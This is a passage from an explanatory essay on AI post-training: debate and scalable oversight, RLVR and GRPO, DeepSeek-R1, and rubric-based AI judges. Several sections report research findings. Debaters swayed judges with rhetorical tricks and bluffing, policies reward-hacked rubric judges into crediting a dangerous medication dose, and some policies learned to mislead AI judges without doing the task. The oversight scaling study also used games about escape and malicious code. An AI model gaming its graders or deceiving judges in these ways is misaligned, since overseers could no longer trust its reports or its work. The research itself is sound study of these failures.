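Supporters of scalable oversight think these methods could extend RLHF to superhuman work, because the person judges only a small disputed point and AI does the rest. In a 2024 experiment described in Michael's talk, judges became more accurate as debaters became better at winning, which is the kind of evidence supporters hope for. The trend reversed when a single adviser replaced the debaters, though partly because the AI judge believed almost anything the adviser argued.

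Critics expect models to get better at persuading judges faster than judges get better at evaluating arguments. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: extra length, needless jargon, a logical fallacy or an attempt to anchor the judge on an early impression. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. A shift of that size towards the wrong side would erase the 7.6-point lead over guessing in Carro and colleagues' trial, although the two studies used different tasks.

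The experiment tested debate under harsher conditions than real training would. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one AI judge. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not expose the trick. Michael's answer to the worry about manipulation relies on the opponent being able to do so, and on rules that let judges reject arguments made in bad faith. If both sides use the same tricks, their effects might largely cancel out, and the truth would need only a small advantage. The worry is strongest where tricks help the false side more, such as when the true answer is complicated or uncertain, as it is for the bridge.

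*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), which studies AI judges without an answer key, recommends making the judge commit to its own answer before it uses the model's. This safeguard is difficult to apply to superhuman work because the judge may not be able to produce a good answer of its own.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They rated models on the Elo scale from chess, where a player 400 points ahead should win ten games in eleven. In their debate game, more capable judges did better and more capable debaters were no better at defeating them, which is the pattern supporters want.

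"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which then oversaw a stronger one still. Every step must succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and two steps with a 72% chance each give 52% overall. With a 400-point gap in general ability, the best number of steps gave a 51.7% chance of success in debate, barely better than a judge who guesses. In three other games (finding a hidden traitor, spotting malicious code and stopping a simulated escape), the chance was between 9% and 14%. These rates fell for stronger systems. They come from simple games in which prompts told models to deceive, so they are poor forecasts for real systems, but they are evidence against assuming that many small steps will make it possible to oversee a much stronger system.

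Even a judge who usually picks the right winner would not be enough to make the debater honest. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) sets out four claims a developer would have to defend: the system has become good at debate, doing well at debate implies that it is mostly honest, it stays honest in use, and its work can tolerate some errors. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to win partly by quibbling and bluffing, which is a reason for caution about the second claim.

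Michael also rejects the argument that a truthful system would solve alignment because people could ask it what to do. A judge can check whether the system followed its instructions, but the instructions may not express what the person wants, and people may be mistaken about what they want. In the bridge case, debate might establish beyond doubt that closing the line for a year is the cheapest way to strengthen the bridge, but the company might have asked for the cheapest option without considering that a village would lose its only rail link.

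## Replacing the reward model with checks on the outcome

Some work needs no rater because a computer can check the result, for example by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or running code against a set of tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with such checks and leaves the rest of the training much the same. Lambert (2026) says in a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, that developers added RLVR to their methods in 2024 and that large-scale reinforcement learning had become the centrepiece by 2025.

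### Scoring answers against one another

The best-known algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains an extra network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, and the group's average reward serves as the expectation. Each answer i then gets an "advantage",

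Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the policy answers a question eight times and two answers pass. A pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each pass an advantage of +1.73 (0.75/0.433) and each failure an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages.

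| Answers that pass, out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all the answers to a question pass or all fail, GRPO has no difference between them to learn from. A policy that solves a question 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 92% of groups. GRPO therefore needs questions that the policy sometimes gets right, which is important to the dispute over whether it can create new abilities.

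Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the slow learning that Razin and colleagues traced to nearly equal scores, since scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 give the same advantages as 0, 1, 2 and 3. The division magnifies small errors in a learned reward too, but a check that returns only pass or fail has no small errors to magnify.

GRPO uses two techniques from earlier methods to limit how much training changes the model. It clips each update, so that changing an answer's probability by more than a set factor doesn't improve the training objective any further, and it usually includes a KL penalty.

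### DeepSeek-R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, showed publicly how far this approach could go. They started with a 671-billion-parameter base model and skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model tried. The reward gave equal weight to getting the final answer right and to putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps.

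The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians. Taking the most common of several answers raised this to 86.7%. During training, its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without having been given examples of this. In the middle of one algebra problem, an intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait" and started again. Some of the improvement came from allowing longer answers. Accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when the developers doubled the maximum length of an answer.

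Guo and colleagues avoided neural reward models in this training for two reasons. They had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking when reinforcement learning runs at large scale, and retraining the models takes computation and complicates the process. Using rules instead let them loosen the KL penalty. They gave it a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the policy could move far from where it began. That would be risky in RLHF, but an answer key stays correct however strange the reasoning becomes. A policy can still game a weak set of tests, though.

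R1-Zero was hard to read, mixed English with Chinese and did poorly at writing. To make a more usable model, DeepSeek added supervised examples and then a final stage of reinforcement learning that combined rule-based checks with reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 preference pairs that one of its earlier models had judged. It used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

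| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Before the final stage | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (% correct) | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (% correct) | 75.8 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval, precise instructions (% followed) | 46.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, chat (% of comparisons won) | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard, chat (score) | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The final stage added 25 points on one chat test and 17 on the other, but less than two on AIME. This supports the earlier reading of InstructGPT, that preference training mostly makes a model more pleasant and useful. The chat gains may be overstated, since AI models judged both tests and DeepSeek had generated its preference pairs with ArenaHard's prompt format. The finished model scored lower on the science questions than R1-Zero, which was trained without preference data.

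These results count against the ability claim as it applies to RLHF, because the large gain in mathematics came from a reward that contained no human preferences. They also show that the learned reward had been limiting ability on checkable problems. The results are less helpful on the bottleneck claim, which concerns alignment, because DeepSeek went back to reward models as soon as it wanted a model that behaved well.

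### How much computing it now takes

Lambert's talk cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI use their combined computing power. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, the share for pretraining (the initial training on text) falls from 67% to 7%, while the share for post-training and reinforcement learning rises from 5% to 55%. The figures for later quarters are estimates. The 55% also covers preference training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with AI graders, so the share for verifiable rewards alone must be smaller.

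Much of the cost comes from long tasks. Lambert shows data from a million attempts that Microsoft AI's models made during one day of training. The median attempt at a mathematics or science problem took 7 minutes. The median software engineering attempt took 93 minutes and 249 turns, and each such attempt may have used millions of tokens.

OpenAI's models give a rough idea of what this spending achieves. SemiAnalysis reports that the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training and reinforcement learning alone drove 18 months of gains. Using the same base model rules out better pretraining as the cause, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from verifiable rewards, better supervised examples, or letting the finished model reason for longer.

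The evaluation organisation METR tracks the progress of finished models by their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model succeeds on half of the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

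That measurement does not isolate the effect of RLVR, but there is circumstantial evidence. Epoch AI, a research organisation, looked for an acceleration in AI progress and found it in three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers had targeted both areas, where answers are easy to check automatically. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have no external tools, but it had too little earlier data to be sure.

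### New ability, or better use of old ability

A model trained with RLVR solves problems that its base model usually gets wrong. Researchers disagree about whether the training created that ability or only made the model use an existing ability more often. Guo and colleagues lean towards the second view, writing that pretrained models "inherently possess substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", which reinforcement learning unlocks. DeepSeek's pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers that OpenAI's models had written.

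The dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

so a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 92% in 256 attempts. An ability that looks absent in one attempt may turn out to be merely rare.

A base model might solve half the problems in a test 40% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. Training could then raise its success rate to 90% on four-fifths of the problems but lower it to zero on the rest.

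| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% | 72% |
| 16 | 57% | 80% |
| 64 | 74% | 80% |
| 256 | 96% | 80% |

The trained model solves more than three times as many problems as the base model in the first row, but fewer in the last. The first row alone is therefore not enough to conclude that training more than tripled the model's ability.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RLVR, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew. In one comparison on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, with 1,024 attempts at each, both models solved 19 problems,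 the base model alone solved another 4, and the trained model solved none that the base model had missed. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR had made the models more efficient at finding answers they could already find, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Training a model on a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, widened that range.

However, pass@k can overstate the ability of base models. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues manually checked the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems and found that it was often valid. They also saw the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass the tests. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the whole result, but it makes the crossover on AIME hard to interpret.

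*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that even bad rewards can improve a model's test score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, gained 29.1 percentage points on the MATH-500 benchmark when trained with correct rewards. It gained 24.1 points when rewarded for wrong answers and 21.4 points when rewarded at random.

Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the model must have had most of that ability already. Shao and colleagues found that it often reasoned by writing code, which suited these problems, and that training made this habit more common even when the rewards were meaningless. They traced the effect of random rewards to GRPO's clipping, which tends to favour answers that are already likely. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked the habit, gained little from the same training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues,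 2025) gave another reason to doubt the gains, reporting that the Qwen model could often complete a MATH-500 problem word for word after seeing only the first part. Much early RLVR research used Qwen models, so a higher score on a familiar benchmark is poor evidence of new ability unless random rewards fail to produce the same gain.

The main reply is that most of these experiments stopped too soon. For *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and code. They periodically reset the reference model to keep training from stalling. The trained model almost always solved some puzzles that the starting model failed however many attempts it was given. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. These results are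 hard to reconcile with the view that RLVR only sharpens abilities a model already has. But the starting model was small and had already been trained on R1's reasoning, so it may have had unusual room to improve.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) partly reconciles the two sides. Its experiments used artificial reasoning problems, so the researchers knew exactly what each model had seen in pretraining. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were difficult but still within the model's reach.

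This result is unsurprising because, under GRPO, problems that are far too hard or far too easy produce no advantages. The same arithmetic shows how a model could improve beyond its starting point. Suppose a base model solves a hard problem once in a million attempts. Training on that problem would be hopeless. But if training on easier problems raises the rate to one in a hundred, the hard problem becomes usable, and learning to solve it may make a still harder one usable.

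Task length also matters. If a job has 50 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about once in 70,000 attempts, and its pass@256 is only 0.4%. If training raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the model finishes 60% of the time. Training has only made a common success at each step more common, but a pass@k test on the whole job would record a new ability. Most published comparisons use short problems and fairly small models, so they are weak evidence about systems that complete a day's work. For AGI in the sense of matching skilled humans, the reliability is valuable whether or not it counts as a new ability, because an employer has little use for a worker who rarely finishes the job.

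### What more training buys

Pretraining improves in a regular way as developers add computing power, which helped companies to justify ever larger training runs. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) looked for a comparable law for reinforcement learning in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 hours of processor time. An S-shaped curve fitted their results:

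R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

Here C is the computing power used for training, R₀ the starting score, A the ceiling, C_mid the amount of computing power at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B the steepness of the curve. If the score starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 10,000 hours and B = 1, the model reaches 40% after 10,000 hours, 50% after 30,000 and 56% after 90,000. A tenfold increase from there adds less than 4 points.

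Khatri and colleagues could predict the result of a 100,000-hour run from its earlier part. They also found that the ceiling depends on the training method. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%, for example, while many other choices affected only how quickly the model approached the ceiling. Their score measures success on unseen problems of the same kind as the training problems, so the law can't be used to predict how well the skill carries over to other work.

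In October 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord drew a bleaker conclusion from charts that OpenAI had published. Going from 20% to 80% on a typical reasoning benchmark took about 100 times as much computing power when the finished model reasoned for longer, but about 10,000 times as much when the extra power went into reinforcement learning. Ord estimated that a gain as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next would need a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. Companies could afford the early increases because they started from almost nothing. Once reinforcement learning made up a large part of the total cost, each further tenfold increase would multiply that total by nearly ten.

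This training is inefficient partly because each attempt provides so little information. In pretraining, a model learns from every token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that on machine-checkable tasks, a model may produce thousands or even millions of tokens before it receives one bit of information. A pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit, when the model passes half the time. If the model passes 1% of the time, each result provides only 0.08 bits on average.

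SemiAnalysis's estimate implies that the cheap period Ord described is over, but progress has not slowed yet. Early in 2026, some forecasters estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and expected that growth to slow once reinforcement learning made up a large share of spending. METR's doubling time in November still implies tenfold growth. Ord's arithmetic could still be correct, because it concerns the return on computing power when methods stay the same, and methods have changed. Khatri and colleagues found that better training methods can raise the ceiling, and companies have also improved their base models and training tasks. The slowdown may also come later than the forecasters expected.

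### Tasks that nobody can repeat

A check is of little use if the policy can't attempt the task thousands of times. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes this argument in a June 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He argues that AI had improved so slowly at using ordinary websites and office software because a task must be "grindable" as well as easy to verify. It is easy to verify whether a parcel was ordered, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents going through its checkout. For a coding problem, developers can start a thousand agents at once, each with an identical copy of the software.

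Developers can get round this by building copies of common websites and applications. Patel thinks AI will soon be good enough at programming to build these copies itself, and that computer use will then improve quickly. But nobody can build a copy of the world for practising starting a business, winning a court case or running an election campaign. The result may take years, and nobody can rerun those years with one decision changed to see what made the difference. The same is true of the railway company's bridge. A computer can check the arithmetic on page 61, but nobody can repeat twenty years of running heavy trains over the bridge.

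People need far less practice than models do, and Patel's argument depends on models continuing to need so much. AI companies are betting that models will come to need less, because training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of settings will teach them to plan, recover from mistakes and pick up new skills within a single session. Models could then handle work they had never practised.

Patel had objected to this bet six months earlier, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argued that if models were about to learn on the job as people do, companies would have no reason to spend heavily on teaching them to use Excel and web browsers in advance. He describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained for that, but Patel's point is that a human worker doesn't need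 custom training for each small task in each laboratory. He accepts that teaching a common skill once, such as using a browser, is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately, but he thinks most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company. Companies' spending is only indirect evidence of how well their models generalise.

Researchers closer to the training are more hopeful. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, told Patel in September that reinforcement learning already generalises in practice. Asked what could prevent superintelligence by 2036, he named a lasting gap between training environments and the real world, which he thought unlikely. Nathan Lambert is less optimistic. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he predicts rapid automation of AI engineering, much of which is easy to verify, but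 doubts that economically valuable superhuman abilities will follow outside mathematics and coding. He also reports that many researchers consider the training environments they buy poor, though the leading companies still benefit from them. Since the environments can be improved, present results may understate what RLVR can do.

DeepSeek's intermediate models provide a small, direct test of whether training on reasoning improves other abilities. The developers produced one of these models by applying reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning to an earlier one. Accuracy rose from 59.0% to 74.0% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 74.1% to 83.8% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam covering many subjects. Chat scores changed little overall, rising from 50.1% to 55.8% on AlpacaEval and falling from 77.0 to 73.2 on ArenaHard. The training therefore improved exam results well beyond mathematics,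 but hardly made the model's replies more likely to be preferred by a judge. Both models date from early 2025, and later training covers far more kinds of task.

In newer results from November, METR included tasks that required judgement, such as designing a new evaluation of AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff did not consider any of the models' designs clearly useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on work that is hard to score.

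The time horizons may be long partly because tasks are scored automatically. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents do substantially worse when graders judge their work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it. Code can pass every test and still be unfit to use. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the commentator Ramez Naam compares benchmark-based estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies' tasks differ from METR's, and Naam converts scores from a general capability index into time horizons, which adds uncertainty. Even a large error in the conversion would still leave a considerable gap.

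Guo and colleagues had already written that reliable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing, so for those tasks DeepSeek used human-written examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Companies have since done more reinforcement learning on such tasks, and Lambert reports that modern training environments rely heavily on language models as graders wherever no check exists.

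## AI judges and written criteria

AI judges brought back the learned reward in a new form. An AI judge is a language model that grades answers according to written instructions. Developers can state what they want in those instructions and revise them without collecting new comparisons, whereas a conventional reward model's standards are stored in its weights, where nobody can read them. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes judges that apply their own criteria from judges that apply an explicit rubric, a list of criteria like the one a teacher uses to mark essays.

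### Sixteen principles in place of labels

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant at Anthropic to avoid harm without any human labels of harmful replies. They wrote 16 principles, which they describe as fairly ad hoc. One is to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

The assistant first answered prompts intended to provoke harmful replies, then criticised each answer against a principle and rewrote it. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewrites, and that model wrote two answers to each prompt. The AI judge received the conversation, both answers and one randomly chosen principle as a multiple-choice question. The judge's probabilities for the two options became the label. The judge replaced human raters on questions of harm, but the researchers still trained an ordinary reward model, using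 182,831 of these labels and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

When the judge reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the policy learned to give extreme replies. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. The Bradley-Terry formula helps to explain why. A 99% label corresponds to a score gap of 4.6, and with β at 0.1 the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the favoured reply by about 10²⁰. A 60% label corresponds to a gap of 0.41, which would multiply the odds by only 58.

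Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than assistants trained on human labels, and it almost never dodged a question. The comparison somewhat favoured the assistant, because the researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer replies that explained their objections, while the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion. Written principles did not prevent overoptimisation. With too much training, the assistant became too harsh or added stock reassurances to most replies.

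### A rubric for each question

General principles are little help in deciding whether a drug dose is right. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. The rubric-writer saw the question and a reference answer, and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, served as the judge. In one version it received the policy's answer and decided whether each criterion was met, and the reward was

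r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion that a computer can check.

One question in the dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, a standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but doctors should start with about 150 because rapid correction is risky. The table applies four of the rubric's seven criteria to three invented answers.

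| Criterion | Weight | Careful answer | Brief answer | Dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results accurately | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Total, out of 3.4 | | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
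| Reward | | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The brief answer gives only the right dose and the reason for it. The dangerous answer shows the calculation, repeats the patient's data and explains why doctors usually begin with a partial correction, but then recommends all 780 mEq at once. It still scores higher than the brief answer. If these three answers formed a group in GRPO, their advantages would be +1.03, −1.35 and +0.32, so training would make the dangerous answer more likely and the brief one less likely. The full rubric includes a pitfall criterion about overcorrection, but it checks only whether the answer mentions the risk, and the dangerous answer does. A criterion against recommending the full dose would catch the mistake, but the rubric's writer would have to think of including it.

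Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one mark from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than adding up the marks for each criterion. RAND, a research organisation, similarly found in a study of automatic grading that judges were less accurate when they graded criteria separately than when they used a single rubric.

Gunjal and colleagues compared written criteria with simpler ways of grading by training the same 7-billion-parameter model with rewards from each. They tested each version on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark for which physicians wrote the criteria.

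| What the judge used to give its mark | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the question and answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| An AI-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| An AI-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Using either a reference answer or a rubric alone raised the score about 8 points above that from a single unaided grade, and using a rubric made from a reference answer raised it 12. Much of the benefit therefore depends on someone already having a good answer, which is hardest to get for work beyond human expertise.

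HealthBench also favours models trained on rubrics because it grades answers with rubrics. In the main experiments, the best rubric method had a relative gain over the single grade given without a rubric of up to 31% on HealthBench, but only up to 7% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. *RubricHub* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained on its large collection of rubrics scored 69.3 on HealthBench, ahead of GPT-5 at 67.2. This result is good evidence that rubric training prepares a model for rubric-based tests, but much weaker evidence that the small model gives better medical advice than GPT-5.

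### Judges that reason before they score

A judge can also write its own criteria. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such judge, DeepSeek-GRM, which has 27 billion parameters. Given a request and one or more answers, it writes principles suited to the request, uses them to criticise each answer, and gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 10. The researchers still used preference data to define a correct judgement. They trained the model with GRPO, usually rewarding it when it gave its top score to the answer that a preference dataset marked as best.

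The judge can produce different principles each time, so developers can sample many judgements and add up the scores. Two answers that both receive 7 in one judgement might total 218 and 231 over 32 judgements. A second reward model can discard the judgements that look least reliable. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared these methods with a conventional Bradley-Terry reward model trained from the same starting model on compatible data.

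| Method | RewardBench | PPE Correctness | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional reward model | 81.7 | 66.7 | 68.6 |
| Ordinary AI judge | 83.4 | 58.8 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 86.0 | 59.8 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgements with filtering | 90.4 | 63.2 | 72.8 |

With one judgement, the reasoning judge beat the conventional model by 1.3 points on average. Adding up 32 judgements increased its lead by 1.1 points, and discarding the less reliable ones increased it by another 1.8. The conventional model was still better on PPE Correctness, where answers are verifiably right or wrong. The later *Skill-RM* also had only a small lead over the best conventional model on RewardBench 2.

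Written principles help an AI judge only if they are good. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o was right 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% with principles it had written itself. Its accuracy rose to 77.8% only when the researchers kept just the principles that had led to correct verdicts, which requires knowing the correct verdicts in advance.

### Use by laboratories in 2026

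*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the company wrote rubric-guided training data and had the model grade its own answers, using reinforcement learning to improve its judging and answering together. The company says this makes scoring highly robust and requires few human annotations, but its account of the method doesn't include a comparison with a separate judge.

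Other evidence of adoption is less specific. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as evidence that rubrics and AI-written judgements matter in large-scale training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), from the data company Scale AI, calls training on rubrics a standard method for tasks without verifiable answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) calls using one model to check another a default oversight tool. These papers and Lambert's account of training environments suggest that use is wide, but nobody has published figures on how many laboratories use these methods or what share of rewards comes from AI judges.

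AI judges are now also used for work that computers can check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise faulty reasoning even when the final answer is right.

### Whether the bottleneck has gone or moved

The hopeful view is that written criteria remove the bottleneck, because developers can read, correct and apply them to millions of answers. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards, so the judge need not be perfect. Simple arithmetic supports this for random errors. If a judge gives the wrong verdict on a random 20% of answers, it passes 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. That gap is smaller than a perfect judge's, so the policy learns more slowly, but still in the right direction.

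Errors that depend on what the policy writes are more harmful than random ones. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise, where the bias might favour long answers, flattery or claims that the answer is good. The noise averages out over many answers, but a policy can get more reward by writing answers that the bias favours.

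In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues separated the judge's mistakes from the rubric's. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, changing only the judge, and used three frontier models as a reference panel. The weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92%.

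With the weak judge, training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores levelled off. On medical questions, the weighted share of the policy's newly earned credit that the panel unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the strong judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as crediting an answer that met only half of a criterion, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

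Training with the strong judge did not make the model better overall. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's medical answers to the starting model's on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model's on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

The content of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent. A rubric-writer can list the facts an answer should mention, but not every way it could mislead. Gunjal and colleagues' results point to the same difficulty, since removing the pitfall criteria from their AI-written rubrics did not change the score. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only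 once and did not test rebalanced rubrics, so they have shown only a correlation.

Changing only the judge more than halved the loss of overall quality on medical questions, and most of the remaining problem seems to lie in the criteria. These results fit the view that, in this setting, better judges move the bottleneck from predicting people's preferences to writing down what they want.

### Empty and padded answers

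Reasoning judges can fail in a way that is harder to notice. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' set-up with a large language model as the "gold" judge and smaller judges trained to imitate it. Judges that scored answers directly led to the same overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues had seen, and giving them rubrics from the gold judge did not prevent this. Policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring received very high gold scores, although both types of judge had agreed with the gold judge to a similar degree on ordinary test data.

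When the researchers read the answers, they found that these policies had learned to mislead the gold judge without doing the task. The answers also fooled GPT-4.1, made by the same company as the gold judge, on a public benchmark. A policy with 8 billion parameters won about 90% of that benchmark's creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above several frontier models. A rising gold score is therefore poor evidence of quality when the gold standard is itself an AI judge, so someone has to read the answers to check whether they have improved.

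Padding is a milder problem, and training on rubrics does not always cause it. Mahmoud and colleagues' policies wrote much longer answers with more false claims. But in a small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model's average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while its answers became 33% shorter. That training lasted only 50 steps and focused on instruction following, where extra material may earn fewer points.

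Some remedies need little extra compute. *Rubric Dropout* hides a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so the policy can't rely on satisfying the same ones every time. This raised the scores a stronger judge gave by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) trained a model from rubrics without calling a judge and matched GRPO. This method avoids the judge's errors, but it is still exposed to errors in the rubric.

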